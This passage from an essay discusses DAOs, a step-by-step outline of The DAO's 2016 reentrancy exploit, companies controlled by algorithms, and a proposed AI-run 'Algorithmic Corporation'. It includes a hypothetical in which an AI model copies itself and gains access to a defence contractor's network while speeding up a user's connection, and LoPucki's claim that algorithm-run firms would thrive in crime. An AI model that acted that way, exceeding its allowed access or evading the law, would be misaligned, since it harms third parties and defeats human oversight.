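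The line between a decentralised organisation and a DAO is hard to draw, because people who control all the information a program receives can also control its decisions. Buterin distinguishes them by whether members are meant to be able to join forces to steer the organisation, which is intended in a decentralised organisation but a fault in a DAO.

Bitcoin normally counts as a DAO on this test, though Buterin thinks it only just qualifies. Its participants each follow their own interests, and nobody chose the resulting ledger. But in 2013 one version of the software accepted an entry that another rejected, and the ledger split in two. The operators of the main mining pools, groups that combine their computers to add entries, met in a chat room and agreed to back one version, which overtook the other after six hours. Buterin says Bitcoin was behaving as a decentralised organisation at the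 time, because users accepted this. His test thus depends on what people regard as legitimate, so nobody could apply it just by reading the code.

Buterin also ranks autonomous agents by versatility. He imagines a cloud computing service that earns money, rents servers and installs copies of itself on them. The simplest version can rent only from a fixed list of companies. A better version could work out how to rent from any company, given a link to the company's website. Later versions would improve their own software and then enter new industries. This ranking comes close to a scale of open-endedness, but a programmer could write even the simplest version in a Turing-complete language. The later versions must cope better with unfamiliar and hostile surroundings, such as a dishonest company that replaces the service's copies with ones that cheat.

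### The DAO

The best-known organisation of this kind was The DAO. According to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, it sold about 1.15 billion tokens in April and May 2016 for about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Token holders could vote on which projects to fund, though The DAO never funded any. Those who wanted to leave could "split" off and take their share of the ether into a new "child" DAO. By Buterin's definitions, The DAO was a decentralised organisation rather than a decentralised autonomous one, despite its name, because people were to choose the projects.

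On 17 June an attacker began to drain it. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, explained the same day that the attacker was calling the split function again from inside itself, and so collecting ether many times in one transaction. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker's contract asked to split off, and The DAO's program sent it ether.
2. The arrival of the ether set off code in the attacker's contract, which asked to split off again.
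3. The program had not yet reduced the attacker's balance, so it sent the same amount again.

An account with a balance of 10 ether could collect 50 by making five such requests, each made before the previous one had finished. The usual remedy is to reduce the balance before sending the money (Osterrieder, 2025, lecture slides). Gas guaranteed that each run would end, but not that the balances would be right.

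Universality didn't cause the flaw. Ethereum's designers had considered a weaker language that would have banned loops and allowed only one copy of each contract to be active at a time. The second restriction would have blocked this attack, because each new request came while the previous one was still open. But a language can have that restriction and still allow loops, so it can be universal and prevent this kind of theft.

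The attacker took 3.6 million ether, about a third of what The DAO had raised, but The DAO's rules kept it in a child DAO for about four weeks. In an open letter included in Osterrieder's timeline, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that following the code's rules was not theft. If The DAO wanted only what its code did, the writer was right. The investors had wanted a return on their money and the attacker apparently wanted the ether, but the program had no aim that the attack frustrated. It kept sending ether as its instructions required, without registering a loss.

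People tried to undo the loss. Developers quickly proposed a change to Ethereum's software that would freeze the attacker's ether, but they dropped it when it turned out to expose the network to a different attack. A group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016) and partly succeeded. The remaining option was to change the ledger. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, noted that the community disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor any other single body could make the decision.

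The change took effect on 20 July, when new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract from which token holders could withdraw their money. No contract had ordered this transfer. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger, had switched to the new version. Some users rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The Foundation backed the new ledger, and in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) cited an online vote and the number of projects that had adopted it.

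The rescue fits the working definition of agency much better than the program does. People noticed a loss, tried several methods and kept going until investors could get their ether back. It is less clear that the community was an agent with a single view, in List and Pettit's sense, because it resolved its disagreement partly by splitting up. According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, the episode helped establish Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who define and uphold the network's priorities.

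This one case shows that people can override a ledger designed to be irreversible, but it can't show how often they would. The theft involved a large share of the network's money, and people might not have acted over a smaller one. Finding out who usually makes the decisions in such organisations would require surveying many of them and recording who makes proposals, who votes and how many tokens each voter holds.

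Reports of the same case also conflict. Fortune described the change as a full rollback that took about 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts, but the attacker had taken 3.6 million, according to a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* describes a transfer from a list of accounts, which is different from undoing every transaction since the attack. The Commission's report concluded that the tokens were securities. Varma, in *The SEC and The DAO*, thinks that conclusion is probably correct but accuses the Commission of suppressing and misrepresenting vital facts. He objects to a passage saying that token holders could vote only on proposals approved by "Curators". This affects who can be said to have decided, because people who choose what goes to a vote may have more power than the voters.

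### Companies controlled by an algorithm

A program can also gain control of money through company law. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already lets people put a company under the control of software.

Bayern's method uses the limited liability company (LLC). Its owners are called members, and an operating agreement sets out its internal rules. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, Bayern says the method depends on two propositions. The first is that an agreement can make obligations depend on any fact that someone could prove in court. Just as a contract to buy a house may depend on the result of an inspection, an operating agreement may commit the company to follow a certain program's output. The second is that an LLC can continue indefinitely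 without members. If both are true, someone could set up an LLC, give it money, put a program in charge and withdraw as a member.

Bayern acknowledges that the second proposition is more controversial. A model statute that many American states draw on says that an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern points out that the operating agreement can override this default. If courts disagreed, two LLCs could own each other, or an LLC could keep its members under an agreement that was practically impossible for them to change. Courts would keep some powers over the company, including the power to dissolve it in certain circumstances.

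The program needn't be sophisticated. An agreement could commit a company to buying heating oil whenever a thermostat has called for heat for 100 hours. The agreement needn't even involve a program. Bayern notes that a dog could control a company if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. He also suggests using the method to have a company carry out the wishes of people who can't legally make contracts, such as adults under guardianship.

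In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's argument and finds it alarming. He says an algorithm in charge of a company would in effect gain the company's rights, including rights to privacy, to a lawyer and to spend money on political campaigns. It could also set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm can't be arrested and needn't fear punishment. Governments would struggle to stop them, since American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can easily move to a place with weaker rules.

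LoPucki makes a good case that the law would offer little resistance, but the danger also depends on what the algorithm can do. A company gives the algorithm a name to trade under, but not the skill to make a profit or hide a crime. As evidence that algorithms could have such skill, LoPucki cites programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and says most commentators think similarly sophisticated algorithms could run profitable businesses. Success at chess doesn't easily support that conclusion, because running a business, unlike playing chess, involves no fixed list of legal moves.

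### The Algorithmic Corporation

There was stronger evidence of AI systems' skill by March 2026, when *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposed a new kind of company designed for AI systems to run. The paper mentions systems that have planned and hosted live events and completed software projects, making many decisions that no person reviewed. It argues that these systems already pursue goals of their own, which can differ from those of their makers and users, so the law will need to influence them directly as well as through the people responsible for them.

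It is hard to tell which AI did what. In one example, an AI model offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and the user accepts. The model makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and many smaller models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the smaller models no longer exist, and no one will admit to running the system that approved the connection.

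Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm.

They propose to do both with the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then pass on limited permissions to other AIs. Every certified action would be traceable to the owner, which provides thin identification. Bayern's LLC without members would fail this requirement because it has no owner.

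The argument about thick identification is more ambitious. AIs need resources to achieve their goals, and A-corps would own those resources. An AI that shared control of an A-corp with AIs that had different goals would risk losing the resources to them, so it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose AIs had conflicting goals would also tend to fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that the surviving A-corps would, over time, become coherent agents that respond to the threat of a fine.

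This is a kind of emergence claim, but the agents are supposed to emerge from property and competition, not from universality. Language models with enough external memory are universal whether or not the law lets them own things. The prediction is also untested. It assumes that AIs can judge one another's goals well enough to choose partners, and that they care about what happens to the A-corp later. The second assumption may fail for a model that exists for twenty minutes to test a router, since it may have no use for money next year.

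Arbel and colleagues say their case is pragmatic and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Companies became legal persons long before anyone proposed putting AIs in charge of them, and nobody had to show that companies were conscious.

### Legal persons, universal machines and agents

Legal personhood, Turing completeness and agency can each occur without the other two, as the first three rows of this table show.

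| Example | Legal person | Turing complete | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLC with no members that owns a field and does nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| An Ethereum contract that can run any program but hasn't received one | No | Yes, given unlimited gas and storage | No |
| A guide dog | No | No | Yes |
| An LLC controlled by a dog | Yes | No | The dog is |
| An A-corp run by language models | Yes | Yes, given unlimited memory | Perhaps |

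The LLC in the first row depends on Bayern's disputed second proposition. If someone dumps rubbish in its field, the company has a legal right to object, but nothing in its operating agreement leads it to do so. The contract in the second row could run a program that detects dumping and sends a complaint, but only if someone supplies the program and pays for the gas. The guide dog will find a way around the rubbish, although it can't own a field.

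When a dog controls an LLC, the law treats the company as the buyer in any purchase the dog triggers, although the only goals behind it may be the dog's. Similarly, an A-corp's goals might simply be those of the AIs in charge. We could test this by replacing the AIs one at a time with others that would have chosen differently on their own. If the A-corp still kept its contracts and pursued its earlier plans, that would be much stronger evidence that it has goals of its own.
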